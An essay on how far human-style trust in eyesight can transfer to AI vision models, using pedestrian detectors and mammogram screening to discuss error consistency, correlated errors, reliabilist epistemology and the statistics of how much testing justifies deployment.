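What we know about eyesight could still help with a model that makes the same mistakes as people. We know that drivers can miss pedestrians in fog or at dusk, and that they seldom miss one standing in plain view at noon. If detectors failed in the same conditions, a company could use this knowledge instead of starting from nothing.

Comparing accuracy won't settle the matter, because two observers can each be right 90% of the time and fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured *error consistency*, which is how far two observers get the same images right and the same images wrong, after allowing for chance. If the observers' accuracies are p and q, chance alone would make them agree on a share of images equal to

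expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If two observers are each right 90% of the time, their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91% of the images, κ is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

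In the experiments, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen standard networks classified the same pictures. Some pictures were silhouettes or line drawings, and others gave one object the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these mixed images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks agreed closely with each other, with a κ of 0.711.

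Those older networks averaged 54% on the silhouettes, against 75% for people, and accuracy has risen a great deal since. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 80 silhouettes to 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones, and 34 beat the human observers. Only four of those 34 also matched the consistency that people show with one another, the best being Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 had a median consistency of 78% of the human level. So a model can now make roughly human mistakes on this task, but high accuracy doesn't ensure that it will.

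Other recent comparisons mostly find a gap between models and people. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested models on new kinds of image distortion, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45. In *HumanVQA* (2026), people and models answered questions about images. The best match between a model and people had a κ of about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the rest when people knew what to look for. Xu and colleagues analysed 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, grouped by how much they lowered human accuracy. None of their models, which were mainly older networks, agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Under strong blur or noise, one common type of network had almost no agreement with people beyond chance. Human accuracy also varied less across types of distortion than the models' accuracy did.

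A low κ may only mean that a model is accurate. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that κ has to fall toward 0 as a model's accuracy on distorted images approaches 100%, because a model that makes hardly any mistakes can't share many of ours. A perfect pedestrian detector would therefore score 0. If a detector does make mistakes, a low κ means that people's mistakes are little help in predicting the detector's.

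People and networks also differ in how often they mistake one category for another compared with the reverse. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measured this imbalance for each pair of categories, using about 83,000 human answers to distorted photographs. People showed some imbalance in 71% of the pairs, but the average gap was only about 4 percentage points. Networks showed an imbalance in 54% of the pairs, with an average gap of about 14 points, because they tended to assign many different images to a few categories. Training on distorted images shrank the networks' gaps but didn't spread them across pairs as they are in people. If a detector with this bias defaults to "empty road" in bad weather, it could be much more dangerous than its accuracy suggests.

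### Easy pictures that leading models get wrong

Images like blurred photographs and cats with elephant skin are rare on the road, so it matters whether models also fail on pictures that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading general-purpose models on 544 elementary questions, some in words only and some with pictures. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

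The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family of questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the study's wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses.

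These failure rates don't measure how often a model goes wrong on ordinary pictures. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that had made at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries, so the test concentrates on questions that models find difficult. The models were also general-purpose systems, and a network trained only to find pedestrians may be more consistent at that task. Even so, the results give us reason to check a model's consistency across similar pictures instead of assuming it, as we do with people. If a person counts the mugs correctly in one picture, we can be fairly sure that she will also count them correctly in a nearly identical one.

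### Adversarial images and unfair tests

An adversarial image has been deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it, often so slightly that people don't notice. The evidence is mixed on whether such images show that machine vision is nothing like ours. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues with networks that received their images through a simulated human retina. When the researchers altered a picture of a cat until these networks classified it as a dog, the picture took on faintly doglike features, and people who saw it only briefly also called it a dog. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that even subtle alterations can sway people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often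 work out which label a machine had given to such an image.

People and machines therefore seem to respond to some of the same patterns, though a slight influence on people in an experiment is a much smaller effect than a driver failing to see a pedestrian.

Firestone interprets such cases using psychologists' distinction between *competence*, what a creature knows, and *performance*, what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping may only show poor control of their hands. Similarly, a network may call a pattern of random-looking stripes a "crossword puzzle" because it has to choose from a fixed list with no "none of these" option. When people had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

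Firestone therefore wants researchers to allow for such constraints before concluding that machines see differently. They can give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or adapt the task to each. Blurring a model's input, for example, makes its behaviour more like ours, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Earlier researchers had found that people recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain size, and then suddenly fail, while networks get worse gradually. But those researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found that the network also failed suddenly when the pieces were chosen to suit it.

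Some differences between human and machine vision remain under a fair test. Firestone's example is a study in which nine networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The task had only two possible answers, and people find it trivial. This difference may not be permanent, since later work has answered parts of the criticism in simple artificial settings.

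*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often compare machines with an inflated picture of human competence, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation". A fair comparison for a driverless taxi is a real driver, who may be tired or looking at a phone.

Firestone's advice is right for a scientist who wants to know whether machine vision works like ours, but somebody deciding whether to put a detector on the road has to care about performance. If a car hits a pedestrian because its camera was too coarse, it doesn't help her that the network would have recognised her in a sharper picture. Similarly, the top models in *Humanity's First Exam* reached 100% on the families of questions when given four tries, so they had the competence, but they couldn't be counted on to use it. For safety, a test is fair if it resembles the conditions of use and compares the model with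 the drivers or radiologists it would replace. Competence still matters to the engineers, because a better camera can fix failures caused by coarse images but not those caused by a lack of competence in the network.

### Checking sight and noticing when it fails

People can check their sight against another sense, for example by reaching out to feel whether a glass door is open. A driverless car can similarly compare its camera images with lidar and radar, so this reason for trusting sight applies fairly well to it, provided the software makes good use of the comparison. The Uber car's radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg, but its software failed to settle on what she was. The sensors also need to fail at different times, which someone has to test. A model that reads only mammograms has no second sense to check against, although the woman may later feel a lump.

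People can often tell when they are seeing badly. A driver with low sun in her eyes slows down because she knows she can't see the road. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) note that people's uncertainty tends to track their mistakes, for example when they judge how similar two things look, while AI systems are often highly confident when they are wrong.

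The same study suggests that training can narrow this gap. The researchers trained several vision models to imitate human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then compared each model's uncertainty with the time people took to answer, since people tend to take longer when unsure. For comparisons between broad categories, the training raised the correlation from between about 0 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. It also improved accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models tend to misclassify.

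People also don't always notice when their sight is unreliable. In the British screening study, the first radiologist missed more than half of the cancers. Some of those tumours may not have been visible yet, but presumably many of the radiologists felt sure of what they saw. People are best at noticing obvious problems, such as glare, and a programmer can make a car test for glare too.

### Every copy makes the same mistake

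If one driver has poor night vision, most other drivers on the road don't, but taxis that all run the same software share its weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated, and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that somebody who tries several providers seems to get several chances, but may in effect get only one. A woman who takes her scan to another hospital for a second opinion learns nothing new if that hospital runs the same model. Two taxis passing the same pedestrian see her from different angles, though, so their errors may not match exactly.

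Error consistency shows how much this matters. Suppose two readers each miss a share e of the cancers. Rearranging the definition of κ gives the share that both of them miss:

missed by both = e² + κ × e(1 − e).

In the table below, e is 10% and the values of κ come from the shape-and-texture experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. The table therefore shows only the size of the effect, not what would happen with real mammograms.

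| Two readers | κ | Cancers both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 10 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 16 |
| Two people | 0.331 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 | 74 |
| Two copies of one model | 1 | 100 |

People's errors are only partly independent, but a second person still catches most of what the first one misses. The table also shows that a model is more useful to a radiologist when its mistakes differ from hers. This advantage is lost in the mammogram case, because no radiologist reads the scans that the model clears.

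Adding a second, different model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found substantial correlations between models' errors, particularly when the models shared an algorithm, training data or an underlying foundation model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found correlated errors among different language models, with stronger correlations among larger models and those from the same company.

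Vision models show similar patterns. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual tasks by 24 models by cause. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures that blend a duck with a rabbit. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle of the range, while classifiers of quite different designs leaned toward "rabbit".

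Shared errors change the risk even when the average number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1% chance of missing a person in an unusual costume. About ten will miss her, and almost certainly fewer than 30. Suppose instead that a company's fleet uses one detector, and there is a 1% chance that it can't detect people in such costumes. The expected number of misses in 1,000 encounters is still ten, but the detector will probably miss nobody. If it does have this flaw, it will miss her every time until somebody stops the fleet.

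Identical copies also have advantages. Testing one copy provides evidence about how all of them will perform in the same conditions, whereas an examiner who has passed one driver knows nothing about the next. Engineers can also repair every copy at once, as Zoox set out to do with its recall over smoke.

### Eye tests and examinations

We don't trust people by default in dangerous work either. We believe a stranger who looks out of the window and says it is raining, but drivers still have to take eye tests and driving tests, and radiologists have to sit examinations. Anyone who wants us to treat models like people should therefore expect models to be tested too.

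The tests for human drivers are short. A driver reads some letters from a distance and drives for a while with an examiner. A company can't assume that an equally short test is enough for its detector, because the human test relies on what the examiner already knows about people. Somebody who can read small letters across a room can almost certainly see a child at the same distance, since these abilities are known to go together in people.

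A model may have one of these abilities without the others that accompany it in people. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives an example close to the pedestrian case. You can rely on a program trained to recognise pedestrians to tell them apart from street signs, but not to read the signs. A human driver can't separate what she knows about pedestrians from everything else she knows. Passing the driver's eye test might therefore show only that a model can read letters on a chart.

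### Which differences affect the starting presumption

Some of these differences affect what it is reasonable to believe before anyone has tested the model. We can check a model against something more secure than the model, which we can't do for eyesight as a whole. We know much less in advance about where a new model will fail than about where a new driver will. And if we wrongly trust one model, we wrongly trust every copy of it. All three are reasons to ask for evidence first, even if the model later turns out to be excellent.

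Overconfidence, sensitivity to blur, weakness against adversarial images and reliance on a single sensor vary from one model to the next, and engineers can measure and sometimes reduce them. These faults affect how reliable a given model is and where a company should use it, but they aren't reasons to distrust every model from the start. Even if a model had none of them, nobody would be justified in relying on it until someone had established that.

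A model's resemblance to people also has to be tested before it can be a reason to trust the model. If a detector made exactly the mistakes that a careful driver makes and no others, the company could apply a century of experience with human drivers to its cars. But the company could find out that the detector was like this only by comparing its outputs with people's judgments over a great many scenes.

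## Deciding whether reliability is enough

Two taxi companies might run the same version of a pedestrian detector on the same streets. One has spent a year comparing its outputs with recordings, and the other has never tested it. If the detector is reliable, "no person ahead" is equally likely to be true in both fleets. Conservatives and meta-evidentialists both want to know what evidence each company has about the detector. For a reliabilist, both companies are justified in believing the outputs whatever evidence they have, because the same reliable process produces them.

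### Justification without reasons

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) retells Richard Feldman's story of two bird-watchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice guesses, while the expert matches the bird against many memories. The expert may not be able to say how she recognised it, but her belief is justified and the novice's isn't. According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, this is because only the expert's belief comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

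The theory suits neural networks because it doesn't require anyone to explain how the network reached its answer. But a process can be reliable in one place and not in another. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so they also land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends Goldman's idea to software under the name computational reliabilism. You are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it would usually give true outputs over a suitable range of cases. Nobody can observe a tendency like that directly, so Durán lists "reliability indicators", which fall into three groups:

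- **Technical performance** covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and how well the software copes with change.
- **Scientific practice** covers whether the software makes proper use of what experts know about the subject.
- **Social scrutiny** covers debate, replication and testing by other people.

Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to pick out criminals from photographs of faces. Its AUC was 0.954, which means that if it were given random photos of one criminal and one non-criminal, it would rank the criminal as more likely to be one about 95% of the time. Durán objects that the network had no connection with anything known about crime, so nobody was justified in believing that a man was a criminal because the network classified him as one.

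A strict reliabilist could reply that if the network were right that often about everyone, its outputs would be justified regardless of what criminologists think. The objection is stronger as a reason to doubt that the network would score as well on other faces, which Durán also doubts. On this reading, the indicators are evidence of reliability.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that computational reliabilism is a hybrid. It requires the process to be reliable, as Goldman does, but also requires people to give reasons for thinking it is reliable. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model can act only on those reasons, so in practice she has to do what a meta-evidentialist would recommend.

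### The indicators in the mammogram case

The technical results are encouraging but uneven. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a model that on its own outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives an average AUC of about 0.89 across studies, but estimates that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. At 0.73, a model shown one healthy scan and one with cancer would rate the healthy scan as more suspicious about 27% of the time. The review therefore recommends that each programme validate its model locally.

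*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* reports that the model in the Spanish trial cleared 19,917 of the 31,301 examinations. Under the AI strategy, radiologists read only the other 11,384, so all the cancers it found were among those. Its higher detection rate is therefore not evidence that the cleared scans were free of cancer. To judge that, you need to know what ordinary double reading and later follow-up found among the cleared scans.

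For scientific practice, the main question is what "normal" means, since a model can match the radiologists' verdicts perfectly and still miss everything they miss. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) includes this kind of question among its indicators, along with whether the cut-off reflects an acceptable trade-off between misses and false alarms.

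Letting a model clear scans alone has the least support from social scrutiny, and the ten-year review doesn't endorse it. The best clinical evidence comes from MASAI, a large Swedish trial. ecancer reported in January 2026 that AI-supported screening in the trial led to fewer aggressive and advanced cancers. But Lehnen and colleagues explain that the software sent lower-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, so a person read every scan. Ferrario and colleagues treat a person and a model working together as a single process with its own reliability. MASAI is good evidence for screening by radiologists and software together, but much weaker evidence for screening by software alone.

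### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A program can be right most of the time and still be useless. Ordinary double reading in the Spanish trial found cancer in 198 women. A program that printed "normal" for all 31,301 women without looking at their scans would have been right about 99% of the time. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, makes the same point with a disease that 2% of patients have, and compares it to a well-known legal example. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus would be right four times out of five, but the evidence has no direct connection with this crash, and a court shouldn't punish the company on that basis.

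A reliabilist can deal with the program that always prints "normal" by measuring its reliability among women who have cancer, where it is always wrong. (Choosing which group of cases to measure is part of stating the claim, discussed later.) Vandenburgh's other example is harder for a reliabilist to answer. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid from chest X-rays, using positive images from one collection and negative images from another. The model tests very well, partly because it has learned to tell the two collections apart by how much space there is above the patient's shoulders.

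Vandenburgh concludes that an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct. Knowledge requires what philosophers call safety, which means the belief could not easily have been false. The Covid model fails this test if a healthy patient would have tested positive by sitting a little differently. Safety also depends on where the model is used. Mistaking SARS for Covid hardly matters where SARS is rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even the model's correct Covid diagnoses could easily have been wrong.

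Knowledge seems too much to ask for in screening. Two excellent radiologists can clear a woman's scan and still miss a tumour too faint to see, so they often don't know that she is free of cancer. The programme can still be justified in treating her scan as normal if the risk of a missed cancer is low enough.

Vandenburgh is right that a shortcut is a warning, because a model that relies on one may fail when it moves to a hospital that positions patients differently. But using an irrelevant feature doesn't always lead to errors. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that has to say whether x is 0 or 1, and is also given an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

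z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, so the program is always right even though it uses y. Looking at how a model reaches its answers is therefore a way of gathering evidence about its reliability, and can't replace testing.

### When being right isn't enough to act

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing an output, but deny that it can justify a decision with serious moral consequences. They discuss COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A prisoner can't tell the program about extenuating circumstances, and the program can't be held responsible for a mistake. They think people must be able to contest such decisions and hold somebody accountable for them, so an organisation must surround the model with a "wrapper" of human procedures.

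This argument applies less well to a single output of a pedestrian detector. Whether somebody is in the lane is a question of fact, and there is no time for an appeal. The pedestrian can instead contest the decision to let these cars use her street. In the mammogram case, a woman could ask for a radiologist to read her scan. If the radiologist then found a tumour, the people running the programme would also learn something about the model.

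Durán and Jongsma (2021), who defend computational reliabilism, argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that reliability justifies believing the results of medical AI, but that doctors still have to deliberate about what to do with them.

### Records, instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning (neural networks with many layers), but argues that this trust doesn't reduce to any familiar kind. It can't rest on past accuracy alone, because training can produce many networks that score equally well on a test but behave differently in use. A test may also leave out many of the unusual situations that arise in the real world, and because the networks are opaque, nobody can work out in advance where they will fail.

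Duede's argument is weaker when the test resembles the use. If a company picks enough test scenes at random from the streets where its cars will drive, the share of people that the detector misses in the test is a good estimate of the share it will miss on those streets, however opaque the network is. Unusual scenes don't make the estimate unreliable, because the company is only counting hits and misses. The argument is stronger when the streets change, or when a few rare misses cause most of the harm. In the wider, ongoing dispute, Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's view that a sound inductive basis can be enough for trusting unexplainable AI, against Fan's objection that its opacity rules this out.

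Duede then compares networks with two kinds of instrument. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas sets off a cascade of electrons, as it must by physical law under the right conditions. We can trust such an instrument without understanding it, as alchemists trusted litmus to detect acids. A computer simulation carries out a procedure, and we trust it because we understand the mathematics behind it. Duede thinks that a network is like neither, because its output comes from a learned function rather than a physical law, and nobody knows what principles the function follows.

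The comparison with litmus seems closer than Duede allows. The alchemists had no theory of acidity, so they had to find out where litmus worked by trying it. Engineers can do the same with a detector, whose function stays fixed until they retrain it. A detector needs far more testing because street scenes vary in countless ways, while only a few things can interfere with a litmus test. But this doesn't show that the detector needs a new kind of justification.

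According to Duede, experts are trustworthy because there are good reasons behind what they say. A physicist may accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because somebody has checked the proof. Duede quotes John Hardwig's principle that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. Even if there are reasons behind a network's outputs, nobody can inspect them, so a chain that leads to the network seems unable to end with such a person.

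Radiologists are a better comparison for a perception model than mathematicians are, because they earn trust largely through their record, as Fred the chick sorter does. Trust in a model can similarly rest ultimately on the people who compared its outputs with biopsies and years of follow-up.

### Who has to hold the evidence

Passengers can't test a detector, and patients can't follow up thousands of scans, but they can still be justified in relying on the word of a regulator or a hospital, just as most of us are justified in believing a bridge will hold. Hardwig's principle still requires someone to have the evidence, however. If the hospital relies on the regulator, the regulator relies on the maker's summary, and the maker never tested the model on women like the patient, then nobody has the evidence and the certificates provide very little justification.

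Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users need certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards and are open to public criticism. A certifier needs what they call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. So the maker can't keep everything secret, even if nobody can fully explain the network.

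The certifier also has to tell users about the system's limits. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot that draws a radiation map for the police. The map covers only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could think a contaminated laboratory is safe. They therefore think reliability depends partly on who is using the result. An inexperienced user who sees "door, 100%" on the robot's screen may feel certain there is a door, while a developer will be more careful.

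They also argue that higher stakes require greater reliability. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect whether a belief is justified, or only whether to act on it.

A reasonable division of the evidence would be:

| Who | What they need to have | What they can take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Test results, design choices, known failures | The findings of competent pathologists or labelers |
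| Taxi company or hospital | Results from its own streets or patients | The maker's account of the design, if a regulator has checked it |
| Regulator | Access to both sets of results, and staff who can check them | Routine measurements, if it audits some of them |
| Passenger or patient | Good reason to think that an independent body has checked the model, and a plain statement of its limits | The results themselves |

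The hospital needs its own results because a model that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgment.

The table leaves out the pedestrian because she may not know that the approaching car has no driver. She doesn't need evidence that the detector is reliable, but the company and the regulator owe it to her to have some. The taxi company that never tested its detector has no such evidence, so it isn't justified in relying on the detector, even if the detector is excellent. It could become justified by getting the other company's results, since both run the same version on the same streets.

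### Replacing your judgment or adding to it

A radiologist with good evidence that a model is reliable still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Lange (2025) compares two answers in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. According to preemptionism, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a recognised authority, whereas the total evidence view is that they should add the verdict to their reasons.

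The case for replacement is that if the model is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgment will tend to make you wrong more often than relying on the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, which Ferrario and colleagues cite, gives this some support. People with AI often did better than people alone, but on prediction tasks they did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. MASAI isn't a counterexample, because it compared radiologists using AI with ordinary screening, not with the software alone.

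Relying only on a model's measured reliability goes wrong when you have relevant information that the model lacks. Suppose Transpara scores a woman's scan below 10, but she also has a lump, and 10% of women with lumps like hers have cancer. (The 10% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the model performs as well on these women as it did in the German study.) Among 1,000 women with such lumps, about 10 of the 100 with cancer and about 834 of the 900 without it would score below 10. Her chance of having cancer is therefore 10 in 844, or roughly one in 80. If her doctor ignored the lump and used the study's figure of one in 1,200 for scans scoring below 10, he would underestimate her risk by a factor of about 15.

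Lange's version of the total evidence view handles this case. On this view, you should defer to a model with a proven advantage unless the question is outside the domain where the model has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or you have evidence that the model probably didn't use. Lange thinks that few current systems have earned this much deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. When none of the exceptions applies, Lange's rule gives the same advice as preemptionism. The practical difference is that Lange's rule requires somebody to watch for the exceptions. Lange adds that watching for them helps experts keep the skills they need to catch a model's mistakes.

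In the mammogram case, no radiologist is watching, so the programme has to build the exceptions into its procedures. For example, it can ask every woman about lumps before her scan and send anyone who has one to a doctor, whatever the model's result. A driverless taxi has nobody to weigh the evidence either, so its engineers have to decide in advance how much a "clear" result from the camera should count when the radar detects an obstacle.

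## Stating the claim and calculating how much evidence it needs

"This detector is reliable" is too vague to test, because no result would clearly contradict it. A testable version might be that, on dry streets in central Phoenix with speed limits up to 35 mph, by day or night, the detector fails at most once per 100,000 encounters to report a person in the lane in time for the car to stop. This version specifies the output, the operating conditions, a maximum error rate and the unit for counting errors.

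The choice of unit can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose a detector checks the road ten times a second, each pedestrian is in view for five seconds, or 50 frames, and the detector misses people in 1% of frames. If the misses are scattered at random, it loses each person for a tenth of a second now and then, and the car still brakes. But if the misses all come from one pedestrian in a hundred whom it never detects, the car may hit her. The company should therefore count encounters and treat a late detection as a miss. In breast screening, the unit should be the woman rather than the image, because a standard examination has four images and a model that misses a tumour in one view but flags it in another has still found it.

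### Reliable over which cases?

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem. Reliabilists judge a belief by the process behind it, but we can describe the same process as "seeing", "seeing at dusk" or "seeing a child at dusk in the rain", and these types of process have different success rates. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) asks a related question about which cases should count when we measure how reliable a machine learning model is.

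If we measured reliability over every possible input, almost any model would count as unreliable. Most possible images are meaningless static, and even a good model can misclassify realistic ones. Buijsman cites an experiment in which a model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses, for example labelling an overturned school bus a snowplow.

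Narrowing the cases until the score looks good is also a mistake. Someone who adds when she should multiply gets 2 × 2 right, so her method is perfectly reliable for that one problem. If we always divided cases this finely, each group would contain only successes or only failures, and calling a method reliable would mean only that it was right in that case.

Buijsman proposes restricting the range in two ways. First, we should count only cases in which the model gives a similar output or should have given one, so that misses count as well as false alarms. Second, the inputs in those cases should be sufficiently similar to the actual one, allowing for plausible changes such as different lighting. The model's success over this range must also be no accident, which for a trained model roughly means that it learned from cases like these. Buijsman leaves a full account of "no accident" to later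 work and doesn't specify exactly how similar the inputs must be.

A model's average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a particular output is justified. Buijsman describes software that classified faces by gender with about 99% accuracy for white men but 65.3% for the group on which it did worst, so the average over everybody would be misleading for both groups. Similarly, a detector's excellent record with adults at noon does little to justify its output when a child may be in the road at dusk.

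Buijsman deliberately defines the range without regard to how often each kind of input occurs. That suits a question about one output, but a company deciding whether to run a fleet also needs to know how often its cars will encounter difficult cases. It could state an overall miss rate for the mix of encounters it expects, plus separate limits for groups the detector might miss more often, such as children and wheelchair users. It should choose these groups before seeing the results. Each limit needs its own evidence, so adding groups increases the testing required.

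### How many misses are tolerable

The maximum error rate should depend on how bad the errors are. Let p be the chance that somebody is in the lane, C the harm of hitting them and B the harm of braking for nobody. If braking always prevents the collision, the car should brake whenever

p × C > (1 − p) × B.

If a collision is 10,000 times worse than needless braking, this means braking whenever the chance of a person exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

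A car that made such a decision every ten seconds, and always drove on at just under this risk, would hit somebody about once every 28 hours. Real cars face a much lower risk most of the time, but hardly anyone would accept a pedestrian being hit to avoid 10,000 needless stops, so the ratio should probably be far higher. It can't be infinite, because needless braking can also injure people, as the Zoox collisions showed.

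To turn the threshold into a requirement on the detector, take the street from the earlier example, where 1% of scenes contain a person and the detector raises a false alarm in 2% of empty ones. If it misses a share m of the people, then after it reports "clear" the odds that somebody is there are

(0.01 × m) ÷ (0.99 × 0.98).

If a collision is R times worse than needless braking, these odds must be no higher than 1 to R, so m can be at most about 97 ÷ R. The table compares this street with a busier one, where 10% of scenes contain a person.

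| How many times worse a collision is | Highest tolerable miss rate, quiet street | Highest tolerable miss rate, busy street |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 103 | 1 in 1,130 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,300 | 1 in 113,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 1.13 million |

The Phoenix claim of one miss in 100,000 encounters roughly matches the bottom row for the quiet street. Even if the detector worked equally well on both streets, its miss rate would have to be about eleven times lower to justify continuing to drive on the busy one.

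In the mammogram case, a radiologist's reading of the scan corresponds to braking. If missing a cancer until the next screening is 5,000 times worse than an unnecessary reading, the programme can clear scans whose chance of cancer is below about 1 in 5,000. This assumes the radiologist would find the cancer. If she would find only half of such cancers, a reading does half as much good, and the threshold rises to 1 in 2,500.

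### The rule of three

Suppose a detector gets through n encounters with pedestrians without a miss. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

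p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean encounters, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1%. To support the claim of at most one miss in 100,000, the company needs 300,000 clean encounters.

The result is a "95% upper bound" because a detector with a miss rate of 3/n or worse would produce a clean record at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the detector is good enough, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low miss rate was before the test.

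If the detector misses one person, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. It becomes 6.30 after two misses and about 10.5 after five. A test with one miss can therefore still support the claim, but it has to be more than 50% longer.

The rule doesn't hold if the trials aren't independent, so a company can't reach 300,000 by counting every frame in which the same few hundred people appear. It also doesn't hold if the company keeps testing new versions until one passes. If engineers test 20 versions, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of a clean record, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company should report every attempt and restart the count when it changes the model.

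### Clearing mammograms

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer, and a model clears 60,000 of the scans without a radiologist reading them. If the limit is one cancer per 5,000 cleared scans, the model may clear at most 12 women who have cancer. It must therefore flag at least 588 of the 600, a sensitivity of 98%. Choosing the 60,000 scans at random would clear about 360 women with cancer.

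By the rule of three, the programme needs 15,000 cleared scans with full follow-up and no missed cancers. If it finds one miss, it needs about 23,700 scans. Full follow-up means finding out what happened to every woman, including those who seemed healthy, which takes years. The programme can avoid the wait by running the model on old scans whose outcomes it already knows.

A model that only just meets the limit would miss an average of three cancers in 15,000 cleared scans, and would pass this test, by missing none, only 5% of the time. Even a model five times better than the limit, with one missed cancer per 25,000 cleared scans, would pass only 55% of the time. If the programme plans from the start for 23,700 scans and allows one miss, the better model's chance of passing rises to about 75%, and a bad model is no more likely to pass than before.

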